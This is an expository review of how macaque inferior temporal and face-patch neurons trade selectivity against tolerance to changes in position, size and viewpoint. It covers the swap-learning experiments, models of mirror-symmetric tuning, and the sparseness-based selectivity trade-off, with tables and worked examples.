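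The neurons were far more sensitive to position than the monkeys' behaviour was. Among 146 responsive cells, the median response to a cell's best shape fell by about 60% between its best position and its worst, and 52% of the cells gave no significant response at one or more of the three positions. The median fall expected from receptive fields measured in an earlier study, which averaged about 10 degrees in diameter, was only 18%.

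Relative tolerance held in nearly every cell where the experimenters could measure it. Of the 54 cells selective for shape at their best position, only 25 were still significantly selective at their second-best position. In 24 of those 25, the best shape still evoked a larger response than the worst. Position therefore mostly scaled the responses up or down, as in the separable cell described earlier, but it often reduced them so much that there was little left to compare.

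Few of these cells alone could have supported the monkeys' performance. DiCarlo and Maunsell calculated how reliably each cell's firing distinguished its best shape from its worst, using the cell's strongest response to the worst shape at any of the three positions. The median shape-selective cell's firing would identify the shape correctly 83% of the time at the cell's best position but only 53% at its worst, where guessing would give 50%. Only three of the 54 cells were reliable at all three positions. But different cells responded best at different positions, so the population could cover the whole region.

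DiCarlo and Maunsell ruled out several artefacts. The effect remained when they redrew the shapes with thicker, less sharply defined lines, and the timing of eye movements did not explain it. They also tested 17 cells at positions farther out. None responded significantly better there, so the original three positions had probably not missed the centres of the receptive fields.

The small size of the shapes may explain the drop in response. Most earlier studies used stimuli about 5 degrees wide and found that responses fell by about 25% when the stimulus moved by its own width. In the 2003 experiment, a shift of 1.5 degrees was 2.5 times the width of the shape. If the drop is proportional to the shift measured in stimulus widths, responses should have fallen by 2.5 × 25%, or about 62%, which is close to the measured drop.

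The same rule would make face cells very tolerant of shifts in the position of large faces. DiCarlo and Maunsell discuss an earlier experiment by Tovée and colleagues, in which cells that responded best to faces still fired at half strength or more when the face was over 10 degrees from the centre. The stimuli were 8.5 to 17 degrees wide. A human face 15 cm wide would cover only 0.6 degrees from about 14 metres away. Face cells might be as sensitive to position for faces at that distance, but the 2003 experiment used no faces.

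The other possible explanation is experience. The monkeys had seen the same few shapes at the same three positions for months, which might have tuned cells to particular shapes at particular positions. At the time, DiCarlo and Maunsell knew of no study that had examined whether experience can change position tolerance in IT.

### Receptive fields in natural scenes

Most measurements of receptive fields use one object on a blank screen, which is unlike what a monkey normally sees. In *The Receptive Fields of Inferior Temporal Cortex Neurons in Natural Scenes*, Rolls, Aggelopoulos and Zheng (2003) recorded from these neurons while two macaques searched a large screen for an object and touched it to get fruit juice. The object appeared either on a plain background or in a photograph of a natural scene.

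During each fixation, the experimenters counted the cell's spikes and measured the distance from the centre of gaze to the object that drove the cell. They defined the receptive field's radius as the distance at which the response halved. Some trials included a second object that did not drive the cell, and the monkey had to touch either that object or the effective one. The table gives the average radius for eight cells tested with objects about 5 degrees wide.

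| Objects on the screen | Plain background | Natural scene |
|---|---|---|
| Effective object alone, monkey searching for it | 38.8° | 11.0° |
| Two objects, monkey searching for the effective one | 23.5° | 9.6° |
| Two objects, monkey searching for the other one | 8.6° | 7.8° |

When there was one object, the natural scene reduced the radius by more than two-thirds. The response to an object the monkey was looking at directly was about the same in both settings, averaging 32.6 spikes per second on the plain background and 33.9 in the scene. The monkey's goal had a large effect on the radius when two objects appeared on a plain background, but almost none in the natural scene.

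Rolls and colleagues completed the experiment's full set of tests on only 17 cells, including the eight in the table, and had to leave out cells that responded to the background. The stimuli used to find cells included both faces and objects, so the averages do not describe face cells in particular.

*Invariant visual object recognition*, a review, attributes the shrinkage to lateral inhibition, which Shi and colleagues suspect also causes the switch of code in face patches. Nearby features suppress the cell's weaker responses, so the cell fires only when the object is near the peak of its receptive field. This peak is usually at or near the centre of gaze, because the visual cortex devotes far more tissue to that part of the image than to the periphery.

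A smaller receptive field makes a cell less tolerant to changes in position, but this may be useful. If every IT cell responded to its preferred object anywhere in a crowded scene, later areas would receive signals about many objects at once. Trappenberg, Rolls and Stringer argue that reduced tolerance in natural scenes may help the brain select one object (*Effective size of receptive fields of inferior temporal visual cortex neurons*). The monkey can then examine the rest of the scene by moving its eyes.

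IT still carries some information about objects away from the centre of gaze. Aggelopoulos and Rolls (2005), in *Scene perception*, showed monkeys five objects at once, one at the centre and four around it, 10 degrees away. Only one of the five, the effective object, drove the cell under study. Of 54 cells, 65% responded differently depending on which of the four outer positions the effective object occupied, compared with only 21% when it appeared alone. Competition between objects therefore makes receptive fields lopsided as well as smaller, and a lopsided field gives later areas some information about where an object is.

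### Learning from what follows what

Two images of the same face can differ more than images of two different faces, so the visual system needs a cue other than similarity, possibly timing, to group images of the same object. An object usually stays in view for seconds, while movements of the eyes, the viewer or the object change its retinal image every few hundred milliseconds. Successive images therefore usually show the same object, and a cell that learned to respond alike to them would become tolerant to changes of size and position without needing labeled images.

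Cells could learn this tolerance through a simple change in their connections. Suppose a large image of a face makes a cell fire, and a smaller image of the same face follows immediately. The cell is still firing when signals from the smaller image arrive. If connections strengthen whenever signals reach a cell that is already firing, the smaller image will drive the cell more strongly next time. Computational models that learn from such sequences develop tolerant units.

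This hypothesis predicts that if an experimenter swapped one object for another whenever it changed position or size, cells would learn to respond to both objects in the same way.

Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, tested whether visual experience shapes cells' tolerance to changes of position. An object appeared away from the centre of a monkey's gaze, and the monkey looked towards it. If the object was at one chosen position, the computer replaced it with a different object while the eyes were moving, so the monkey regularly saw the first object at that position and then the second at the centre of gaze. Within hours, cells became less selective between the two objects at the chosen position.

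These swaps always accompanied eye movements, so the learning might have occurred only with eye movements. Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, removed the eye movement and changed the objects' size instead. Each day they placed an electrode at one site in anterior IT and recorded the combined spikes of several neurons near its tip. From a set of 96 objects, they picked one that the site preferred, P, and one that drove it less, N. They measured the site's responses to both at widths of 1.5, 4.5 and 9 degrees.

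The monkey then looked freely at a screen on which P or N appeared at random places. The object changed size a tenth of a second after the monkey's gaze landed on it. On days when 9 degrees was the swap size, a change between 4.5 and 9 degrees also turned P into N or N into P, while a change between 4.5 and 1.5 degrees, the control size, left the object the same. On other days, 1.5 degrees was the swap size and 9 degrees was the control. The monkey saw images at the swap and control sizes equally often, so fatigue from repeated viewing should have affected both alike.

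After about an hour of viewing, the experimenters measured the responses again and repeated the cycle for as long as the session allowed. At the swap size, the difference between the responses to P and N shrank by an average of 9.2 spikes per second for every 800 swaps, as responses to P fell and responses to N rose. The difference did not change significantly at the control size. A second pair of objects, which the monkey saw only during the tests, showed no such change.

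In this experiment, the objects changed abruptly, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. A second experiment used smooth sequences in which the object grew or shrank over a fifth of a second while gradually turning into the other object. The selectivity of 15 new sites fell by 10.3 spikes per second at the swap size and did not fall at the control size.

In a third experiment, size changed in only one direction at each site, for example from small to large. Selectivity changed more for the second image in the sequence than for the first. The simple mechanism predicts this, because activity left over from the first image modifies the connections that carry the second. Selectivity also fell at an intermediate size that the monkey had never seen during the swaps, so the visual system may not need to experience every size of every object.

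### Size and limits of the learning effect

An hour of viewing, or roughly 400 swaps, reduced selectivity at the swap size by about 5 spikes per second, a quarter of its initial value. Position swaps had reduced selectivity by a similar amount. Across the first two size experiments, 17 of 42 sites (40%) showed a significant loss of selectivity at the swap size within one session, compared with three at the control size.

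The average site initially fired about 20 more spikes per second to P than to N. It lost about half of that difference in two hours, so it still preferred P. Under the hypothesis, the preference would eventually reverse, but the sessions were too short to show this in strongly selective sites. Li and DiCarlo therefore looked at sites that had started with only a weak preference at the swapped size or position, and found that several of these did reverse.

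Breaking tolerance in an adult does not show that the same process builds it. The best evidence that it does comes from sites that preferred P strongly at the medium size or central position but only weakly at the control size or position. At these sites, the control sequences, in which the object stayed the same, increased the preference for P. Li and DiCarlo grouped the sites using separate data from those in which they measured the change, which guards against mistaking chance fluctuations for learning. However, the monkeys were adults with a lifetime of ordinary visual experience, so the experiment cannot show how tolerance develops in infants.

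The effect in spikes per second is hard to interpret because each recording combined an unknown number of neurons. Single neurons showed an effect in the same direction, including one that was recorded for about three hours. The experimenters did not select face cells, so the rate of learning in face patches could differ. They also could not tell whether the learning required attention, arousal or reward. The change was present in the earliest part of the response, about 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, so slow feedback from other areas is unlikely to explain it.

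The swap experiments make it more credible that experience explains the small receptive fields DiCarlo and Maunsell found. In their task, the monkey nearly always made a small eye movement towards a shape that appeared off-centre, but the computer removed the shape during the movement. The monkey therefore did not see the same shape arrive at the centre of its gaze, which would normally link the two images. The monkeys did have some of this experience, because they also saw the shapes in free-viewing experiments, and the small size of the shapes may still account for most of the effect.

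Changes in IT matter for recognition only if they alter what an animal or person can tell apart. Li and DiCarlo point to an earlier experiment in which people saw objects swapped during eye movements and afterwards confused those objects more often across positions. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) uses a model of how single IT neurons change with experience to make quantitative predictions of how people's recognition changes after unsupervised viewing. Because the study compares monkey neurons with human behaviour, it doesn't show whether changes in a given animal's IT cells cause that animal's mistakes.

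## Tolerance to changes of viewpoint

When the image of a face moves or grows on the retina, the same parts stay visible in the same arrangement, but when the head turns, some parts disappear, others appear and the outline changes. A cell therefore cannot keep its preferences across views just by covering a larger region or a wider range of sizes. Chang and Tsao's recordings, which support the axis model, do not show how cells keep their preferences when the head turns, because they used only faces seen from the front.

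Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded from the face patches ML, MF, AL and AM while macaques looked at 200 photographs of 25 people in eight head orientations: left and right full profile, left and right half profile, facing straight ahead, facing up, facing down, and seen from behind. Cells in ML and MF gave such similar results that they combined the two patches, usually written ML/MF.

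### From single views to individual people

The responses of most ML/MF cells depended strongly on the view. A cell that preferred profiles responded to either the left or the right profile, but not both.

In AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to a full profile as to frontal faces. Unlike profile cells in ML/MF, these cells responded almost equally to left and right profiles, with the weaker response averaging 92% of the stronger. Other AL cells responded most strongly to faces looking straight ahead, up or down. A cell has mirror-symmetric tuning if it responds alike to two mirror-image views but differently to other views.

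Eight orientations are too few to map a cell's tuning in detail, so Freiwald and Tsao also recorded from 57 AL cells while displaying a computer-generated head turned at random around three axes. In 43 of these cells (75%), the response peaked at two separate, mirror-image orientations.

The profile cells also explain why AL had looked less face-selective than ML/MF. In a standard test with faces, bodies and objects, 90% of the visually responsive ML/MF cells responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images, compared with about 62% in AL. But the test used only frontal faces, and many AL cells that did not respond to these, or responded less to them than to other images, responded well to profiles.

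In AM, head orientation affected responses much less. Some cells responded to nearly every face from every angle except behind. Others responded strongly to only two of the 25 people, but from almost every angle. Some of these selective cells had responded to none of the faces in the standard test.

The share of cells whose responses depended significantly on who was shown rose from 19% in ML/MF to 45% in AL and 73% in AM. This alone does not show that AM encodes identity across views, since a cell could respond most to one person in left profile and to a different person from the front. To test whether it does, Freiwald and Tsao compared the responses of whole populations of cells.

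Each photograph evokes a list of firing rates, one for each cell. The experimenters calculated the correlation between the lists for every pair of photographs and arranged the results in a 200-by-200 grid called a population similarity matrix. Photographs of the same view sit next to each other, so the grid divides into blocks of 25 by 25. If a population responds mainly to the view, whole blocks show high similarity. If it responds similarly to the same person across views, diagonal stripes appear in the blocks that compare different views, because each stripe marks the pairs that show the same person.

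The next table gives idealised patterns for one photograph, the left profile of person A.

| Compared with the left profile of A | View-specific | Mirror-symmetric | View-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile of B | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Right profile of A | Different | Most similar | Most similar |
| Right profile of B | Different | Similar | Different |
| Frontal view of A | Different | Different | Most similar |

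The ML/MF matrix was close to the view-specific pattern, with high-similarity blocks along the main diagonal and no visible stripes elsewhere. The AL matrix also had blocks for mirror-image views, with stripes for some combinations of views, such as the left and right profiles. In the AM matrix, stripes ran through all the views except the back of the head. For example, AM's response to person 7 in left profile was more similar to its response to person 7 looking up than to its response to person 12 in left profile.

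### Order of the patches and a model of pooling

AM could build its view tolerance directly from ML/MF signals, in parallel with AL, or it could receive signals that AL has already processed. The timing favours the second route. Cells responded after an average of 88 milliseconds in ML/MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM. If AM depended mainly on a direct connection from ML/MF, it should have responded at about the same time as AL. The AM similarity matrix also contained traces of mirror symmetry, as expected if AM received signals from AL.

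Freiwald and Tsao proposed a three-level model. Each cell at the first level responds most to one person in one view. A cell at the second level adds inputs for mirror-image views of the same person, such as the two full profiles, or for the straight, up and down views. A cell at the third level adds inputs for all views of that person. Cells with different preferences also inhibit each other, which keeps responses selective. The model produced similarity matrices with the same blocks and stripes as those from the recorded cells.

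In AL and AM, identity information that generalised across views peaked well after the average firing rate did, while in ML/MF it did not grow with time. A single sweep of signals through three levels does not explain this time course. Freiwald and Tsao suggest that signals within and between patches refine the representation, which fits the later change of code that Shi and colleagues found in ML and AM.

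The model also leaves out how a cell comes to receive inputs for different views of one person. If the person is unfamiliar, the cell cannot have acquired these inputs through the monkey watching that person turn. Freiwald and Tsao say the monkeys had never encountered the faces in real life. A later paper on the same recordings corrects this, reporting that the monkeys had interacted with four of the 25 people.

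### Reading out identity and head orientation

That later paper, Meyers, Borzello and colleagues (2015), *Intelligent Information Loss*, tests how well a decoder can identify people from the activity of cells in each patch. The researchers repeatedly drew 40 cells at random from a patch and trained the decoder on the cells' responses to 25 people shown at one head orientation. The decoder compared weighted sums of the cells' spike counts. The researchers then tested it on other presentations of the same orientation or on a different one. Guessing would give 4% correct.

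With ML/MF cells, the decoder worked for the orientation it had learned and, weakly, for some similar ones. With AL cells, it also worked for every other orientation except the back of the head, and it generalised especially well from one profile to the other. With AM cells, it generalised best and performed above chance even on the back of the head. Since no facial features are visible from behind, AM must also carry information about hair, head shape or skin tone. The decoder generalised much better between views that showed the face, so these cues do not account for all of AM's view tolerance.

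AL and AM distinguished people about equally well when the orientation stayed the same, so AM's advantage lies in identifying them across different views.

Meyers and colleagues also trained a decoder to identify head orientation from cells' responses to photographs of 20 people and tested it on the other five. It was less accurate with AM cells than with ML/MF or AL cells, even when it used only the few cells most sensitive to orientation. But it still did far better than chance, so AM reduces the information about orientation without removing it. These analyses use the recordings from 2010, so they describe those cells more precisely but do not independently replicate the finding.

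### View tolerance outside the face patches

Okamura, Fukano and colleagues (2025), in *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex*, asked how well IT cells generalise across views of unfamiliar objects. They made sets of four similar objects by deforming a common prototype, and rendered each object from four angles 30 degrees apart. With some sets, two monkeys practised a task in which they saw different views of one object in sequence and had to respond when the object changed, so they had to learn which views belonged together. With other sets, they saw the same four views of each object but never had to connect them.

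The researchers trained a decoder to separate one object from the other three at one angle, then tested it at other angles. With 60 cells from anterior IT and objects whose views the monkeys had learned to connect, the decoder performed significantly above chance after rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees. For objects the monkeys had only seen, it generalised over just 30 degrees with anterior cells. With posterior IT cells, it generalised over 30 degrees at most for both kinds of object.

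The effects were small. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the decoder's d′ levelled off at about 0.28, which corresponds to choosing correctly between two objects about 58% of the time. At the trained angle it was 2.53, or about 96%. The result for 90 degrees was significant only in an 80-millisecond window, and only when the researchers combined the two monkeys' cells.

AM's much broader tolerance may partly reflect a lifetime of seeing faces. Another possible reason is that face-patch recordings in effect select cells that respond best to faces, while Okamura and colleagues did not select cells that responded best to their objects' category. Practice in connecting views seems to help, which fits the idea that cells learn from successive images. However, Okamura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which animals learned to tell objects apart at each of several angles, without having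 to connect the angles, and still generalised over up to 60 degrees. Successive views of the same object are therefore not the only possible source of view tolerance.

### Mirror symmetry from learning the views of one face

The pooling model includes mirror-symmetric cells because AL has them, but does not explain why they exist. Freiwald and Tsao suggested a social reason, since a face turned away means much the same whether it points left or right. Mirror symmetry may instead be a by-product of learning. Mutch, Leibo and colleagues (2011), in *Neurons That Confuse Mirror-Symmetric Object Views*, noted that this symmetry had also emerged in simple hierarchical models.

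Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, started from the problem of strangers. Suppose the visual system has stored many views of a few familiar people. A new face that resembles one of them in left profile will usually resemble that person in right profile too. A cell can therefore add up the similarity between the new face and every stored view of familiar person *k*:

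μₖ(x) = η(w₁·x) + η(w₂·x) + …

Here x is the image of the new face as a list of numbers, each w is a stored view of person *k*, and η is a function such as squaring. When the new face turns, a different stored view matches it best, but the sum stays roughly the same. Many such cells, each storing views of a different familiar person, would describe a stranger by how much the stranger resembles each of those people.

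Storing separate snapshots is not a plausible job for a neuron, so Leibo and colleagues replaced it with Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when its input is active while the cell fires. They used a version called Oja's rule:

Δw = α(yx − y²w)

Here w now lists the strengths of the cell's connections, y = w·x is its response and α sets the speed of learning. The first term strengthens connections from active inputs, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights end up equal to the first principal component of the cell's inputs, the direction along which the inputs vary most. If cells also inhibit one another, other cells learn further components.

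Mirror symmetry follows in three steps. Let R be the reflection of an image about its vertical midline, and suppose the cells receive images of a single face turning from left profile to right profile.

1. A face is roughly symmetric, so its image at 40 degrees to the left is the mirror image of its image at 40 degrees to the right. Reflecting the whole set of images only changes their order. The matrix C, which records how the inputs vary together, therefore stays the same, and CR = RC.

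2. A principal component satisfies Cw = λw, where the number λ measures how much the images vary along w. It follows that C(Rw) = R(Cw) = λ(Rw), so the reflected component Rw is also a component with the same λ. If only one direction has that λ, then Rw must be a multiple of w. Reflecting twice restores the original, so the multiple can only be 1 or −1. A component with Rw = w is even, and one with Rw = −w is odd.

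3. The response to a mirrored image is w·(Rx) = (Rw)·x, which equals w·x for an even component and −w·x for an odd one. Squaring removes the difference in sign, so the cell responds equally to both images.

If an even and an odd component have the same λ, a cell could learn a mixture of the two, and its response need not be symmetric.

A made-up two-pixel image illustrates the result. The components of the three views below point along (1, 1), which is even, and (1, −1), which is odd.

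| View | Pixels | Even component | Odd component | Odd component squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Front | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Right profile | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The last column looks like an AL cell that prefers profiles. This resemblance depends on the squaring, because a cell that instead replaced negative values with zero would respond only to the left profile, like a cell in ML/MF.

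With enough components, the model judged whether two images of computer-generated heads showed the same unfamiliar person about as well as a model that stored every view. Leibo and colleagues also proved that several other learning rules give approximate view tolerance. But when they simulated one, independent component analysis, the intermediate cells were not mirror-symmetric. They concluded that explaining AL apparently requires Oja's rule, in which case AL's mirror symmetry would be a clue to how the cortex learns.

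### Mirror symmetry from features and pooling

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, found that ordinary networks trained to name objects also produce mirror symmetry, so it is not a clue to Oja's rule. They rendered 225 objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For each layer of AlexNet, they made a table of how much its responses differed between every pair of views. Their index of mirror symmetry is the correlation between this table and the same table with left and right views exchanged. It is 1 for perfect mirror symmetry and near 0 when a layer barely distinguishes views.

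For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in fc6, the next layer. It stayed low for fruit and flowers, which have no clear left and right halves. For cars and boats it was high from the first layer, probably because their fronts and backs are also roughly alike, so even a side view is nearly symmetric.

Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the jump to two conditions. The last convolutional layer must be approximately reflection-equivariant, meaning that a mirrored image produces a mirrored map of responses. The next stage must pool across the map. If a feature produces the responses (0, 5, 1) from left to right, its mirror image produces (1, 5, 0), and both add to 6. A frontal view contains different features and can give a different total, so the pooled unit still distinguishes profiles from frontal faces.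 Replacing fc6 with a plain average over each map gave nearly the same mirror symmetry, which suggests that fc6 does not need specially learned weights to produce it.

The architecture supplies the pooling, but a convolutional network is not automatically equivariant to reflection. To find out which kind of training makes it so, the researchers trained four networks of identical design:

| Training images | What the network had to learn | Mirror symmetry for faces |
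|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Ten categories of symmetric objects | Considerable |
| Digits on house numbers | Ten digits, most of them asymmetric | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored | A 7 and a mirrored 7 are the same category | Considerable |
| The same images as above | A 7 and a mirrored 7 are different categories | Low |

None of the four training sets had a category for human faces, so mirror-symmetric tuning to faces does not require training on faces. The last two networks were trained on the same images and differed only in the answers they had to produce. The tuning therefore depends on whether the task rewards treating an image and its mirror image alike. Recognising symmetric objects does, because a car must be labelled as a car whether it faces left or right.

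Even untrained networks have some units that are mirror-symmetric by chance. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed an earlier report of such units, but found that the criterion used there also counted many asymmetric units. Under a stricter criterion, the trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in its first fully connected layer as untrained networks of the same design.

These networks learned by reducing errors in their answers, not by Oja's rule, so mirror symmetry in AL is not good evidence that AL learns by that rule. It is also not evidence that view tolerance requires a mirror-symmetric stage, because other models go directly from single views to view tolerance.

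### How to tell the accounts apart

Testing cells with new symmetric objects would not distinguish the two accounts well. Farzmahdi and colleagues predict that regions of IT that process other objects at the same level as AL should also have mirror-symmetric cells, even for objects the animal has never seen. But the third step of Leibo's derivation holds for any image x, so a cell whose weights are even or odd responds equally to every image and its reflection, whether or not the image shows a face.

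Bodies provide a partial test of the prediction. In *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons*, Raman, Bognár and colleagues (2025) showed two monkeys 720 images of an artificial monkey with a blurred face, in 45 poses and 16 views. They recorded from a middle and an anterior body patch, regions that respond more to bodies than to other things, and used a model to predict the responses from the positions of body parts. Treating mirror-image views as the same improved the model's predictions for the anterior patch but worsened them for the middle patch. This parallels the difference between AL and ML/MF. However, the natural poses were not fully symmetric, so opposite views were only rough mirror images. Monkeys also see other monkeys turn around every day, so learning by Oja's rule could produce the same result.

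Changing the position of the face distinguishes the two accounts better. In Leibo's model, the reflection is about the midline of the input image. If the left and right profiles of a face both appear 5 degrees to the right of the midline, they are not reflections of each other about that line, so the cell need not respond to them equally. Pooling over equivariant features predicts equal responses wherever the two profiles appear. When Farzmahdi and colleagues compared the models, Leibo's was mirror-symmetric only about the centre of the image, whereas the trained convolutional networks were mirror-symmetric across the visual field. Freiwald and Tsao had found that AL cells tolerate changes of position better than ML/MF cells do, which favours the pooling account. A direct test would be to record from AL cells while presenting both profiles at the same place away from the centre of gaze. Leibo's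 model could still account for equal responses if an earlier stage had already removed most of the effect of position.

A second test would limit an animal or a network to seeing faces from the left, while letting it see other symmetric objects from both sides. The set of face images would no longer contain its own reflections, so Oja's rule applied to faces should not produce mirror-symmetric cells. If Farzmahdi and colleagues are right, equivariant features learned from the other objects should still make the responses to faces mirror-symmetric.

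A more basic objection is that some apparent mirror symmetry may come from simple image properties. Revsine (2024) found that brightness and contrast in two collections of face photographs change in the same way whether the head turns left or right. A simulation that combined these biases with growing connections between the two halves of the brain reproduced much of the mirror symmetry seen in human brain imaging. Farzmahdi and colleagues had equalised the average brightness and contrast of their objects. But Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025), in *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, report that similar biases remain in those images, and that such corrections fail when a network or visual system gives extra weight to the centre of the image.

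The objection makes the index less reliable as an absolute measure of mirror symmetry. It does not explain the difference between the two networks trained on mirrored digits, because both were tested on the same images, with the same biases.

Mirror images also cannot explain all of AL's tolerance. In *View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks*, Zhu, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained to recognise people. The training photographs included horizontally flipped copies under the same names, which in effect trained it to ignore reflection. Its later layers responded similarly to heads turned equally far left and right, but not to heads turned up and down, which are not mirror images of each other. AL, however, groups faces looking up, down and straight ahead together. Neither Leibo's derivation nor the pooling of mirrored features explains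 that grouping.

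## How selectivity and tolerance combine in single cells and populations

Some of the AM cells that Freiwald and Tsao recorded responded strongly to only two of 25 people, and did so at almost every viewing angle. A single cell can therefore be both highly selective and highly tolerant, at least to changes of viewpoint. To find out how common this is, experimenters have to measure both properties in many cells.

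The usual measure of selectivity in such studies is the sparseness index, S. For a cell tested with n stimuli:

S = [1 − (mean response)² / (mean squared response)] / (1 − 1/n)

S is 1 if the cell responds to only one stimulus and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Here are four invented cells, each tested with four stimuli.

| Responses | (Mean response)² | Mean squared response | S |
|---|---|---|---|
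| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 6.25 | 25 | 1 |
| 8, 4, 2, 2 | 16 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.80 |

The last row is the second row minus 2 spikes per second, as if the second cell fired at that rate without any stimulus. Subtracting this spontaneous rate more than doubles S. Subtraction also raises S for real cells. Rolls and Tovee used a version of the index that is high for broad responses. Their cells averaged 0.65 over 68 stimuli, or 0.33 after they subtracted the spontaneous rate, which correspond to S values of 0.36 and 0.68.

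Unlike the face selectivity index, S does not depend on which stimuli drive the cell. A cell that fired equally to every face and to nothing else would have an S of about 0.5 if half the images were faces, and about 0.9 if a tenth were. Its face selectivity index would be 1 in both cases.

### A trade-off in single cells

Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, found that more selective neurons tended to be less tolerant. A cell that responds only to a unique combination of features might instead have been tolerant automatically, because the combination identifies the object wherever it appears. The researchers recorded from 94 neurons across anterior IT in two monkeys, using 213 greyscale pictures, mostly of real-world objects about 2 degrees across.

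For each cell, the experimenters picked an object that drove it strongly. They then measured how much of the response remained when they moved the object up and down, varied its width from 1 to 6 degrees, cut its contrast to 3% or less, or added clutter (a second object that barely drove the cell).

S ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.4. It correlated negatively with all four kinds of tolerance, with coefficients from −0.3 to −0.46. Receptive fields were on average more than twice as wide in cells with S below 0.35 as in cells with S above 0.64. Clutter hardly affected the less selective group, but in the more selective group, the response to two objects fell to roughly the average of the responses to each one alone.

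Zoccolan and colleagues measured selectivity and tolerance from separate presentations, so chance fluctuations in one measure could not produce the correlation. The trade-off also appeared in 49 cells tested with sets of shapes that changed gradually from one object into another. Cells with brief spikes, which are probably inhibitory, tended to be less selective and more tolerant, but the trade-off remained without them.

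The correlations are modest. A coefficient of −0.46 means selectivity accounts for about 21% of the variation in tolerance, and −0.3 means 9%. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, since the experimenters could test only a few sizes and positions per cell. They also did not rotate objects in depth, so their results do not conflict with the finding that AM cells tolerate changes in view.

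With even a modest trade-off, the choice of cells affects how much tolerance researchers find. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory chose about half its cells because they were very selective, and clutter reduced their responses more.

### AND-like tuning

Zoccolan and colleagues explain the trade-off by AND-like tuning, in which a cell fires strongly only when all its inputs are close to their preferred values. A convenient formula for such a cell with k inputs is:

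r = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₖ − cₖ)²] / 2σ²)

Each x is an input from an earlier cell, each c is the preferred value of that input, and σ sets how much an input can differ from its preferred value before the response drops much.

Suppose a random image has a 50% chance of bringing each of a cell's inputs close to its preferred value, independently of the others. Half of all images will then match a cell with one input, but only one in 256 will match a cell with eight. If moving the cell's preferred object shifts every input by half of σ, the response falls to 88% of its maximum with one input and to 37% with eight. Adding inputs or reducing σ makes a cell more selective and less tolerant.

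The brain presumably also has mechanisms that build tolerance. In many models of the ventral pathway, AND-like units alternate with OR-like units, which respond if any of their inputs is active, for example when a feature appears at any of several positions. Zoccolan and colleagues ran their pictures through a model of this kind and still found a trade-off between selectivity and tolerance among the units representing IT cells. The simulations show that AND-like tuning can produce the trade-off, but nobody fitted them to the recorded cells, so other mechanisms remain possible.

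### Sharp along every dimension

Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, argued that the trade-off is one case of a more general rule. They tested 99 IT neurons with eight white silhouettes, including a face, a camel and a jug. They morphed the silhouettes into one another in small steps and changed their size, position and orientation.

Cells that responded to few of the eight silhouettes were also sharply tuned to the small steps between shapes, with a correlation of 0.90. In a separate test of 28 neurons, those selective for shape also tended to be selective for texture. Zhivago and Arun concluded that some cells are sharply tuned along every dimension and others are broadly tuned along every dimension. On this view, a sharply tuned cell also changes its firing with size and position.

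This conclusion makes it important to distinguish absolute from relative tolerance. Zhivago and Arun defined a cell's absolute tolerance for one shape as 1 − (R_max − R_min)/(R_max + R_min), where R_max and R_min are its strongest and weakest responses to that shape across sizes, and averaged this over shapes. They defined relative tolerance as the correlation between the cell's responses to the shapes at one size and its responses to the same shapes at another. Two hypothetical cells, tested with three shapes at two sizes, show how much the two measures can differ.

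| Cell | Responses at 3° | Responses at 6° | S at 3° | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 40, 8, 4 | 10, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Broad | 30, 28, 26 | 25, 27, 26 | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.5 |

The sharp cell's response to every shape falls by three-quarters, with its relative preferences among the shapes unchanged. The broad cell's overall firing hardly changes, but the shape that evoked its strongest response at 3 degrees evokes its weakest at 6.

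The recorded cells showed a milder form of the same pattern. Sparseness correlated negatively with absolute tolerance to size, position and orientation (−0.77 to −0.85), but positively with relative tolerance (0.33 to 0.55).

Part of the positive correlation could come from noise. A sharply tuned cell has a wider range of responses, so noise is less likely to change their order. When Zhivago and Arun corrected for the consistency of each cell's responses, the correlations fell to between 0.23 and 0.31 but remained statistically significant.

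Zoccolan and colleagues had made a rougher check by counting how often a cell responded more to a poorly effective object than to the effective one. Changes of size reversed the preference in 0% of tests on highly selective cells and 4% of tests on weakly selective cells. The corresponding figures were 15% and 7% for changes of position, and 23% and 14% for changes of contrast. The reversals were small and probably came from noise when a cell barely responded to either object. Still, in both studies, highly selective cells kept their preferences better than weakly selective cells only when size changed.

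AND-like tuning is compatible with Zhivago and Arun's rule. A cell with a small σ tolerates little change in its inputs, whether from a new shape, a new size or a new position. Their results count against the idea that greater selectivity always means less tolerance, because that holds for absolute tolerance but apparently not for relative tolerance.

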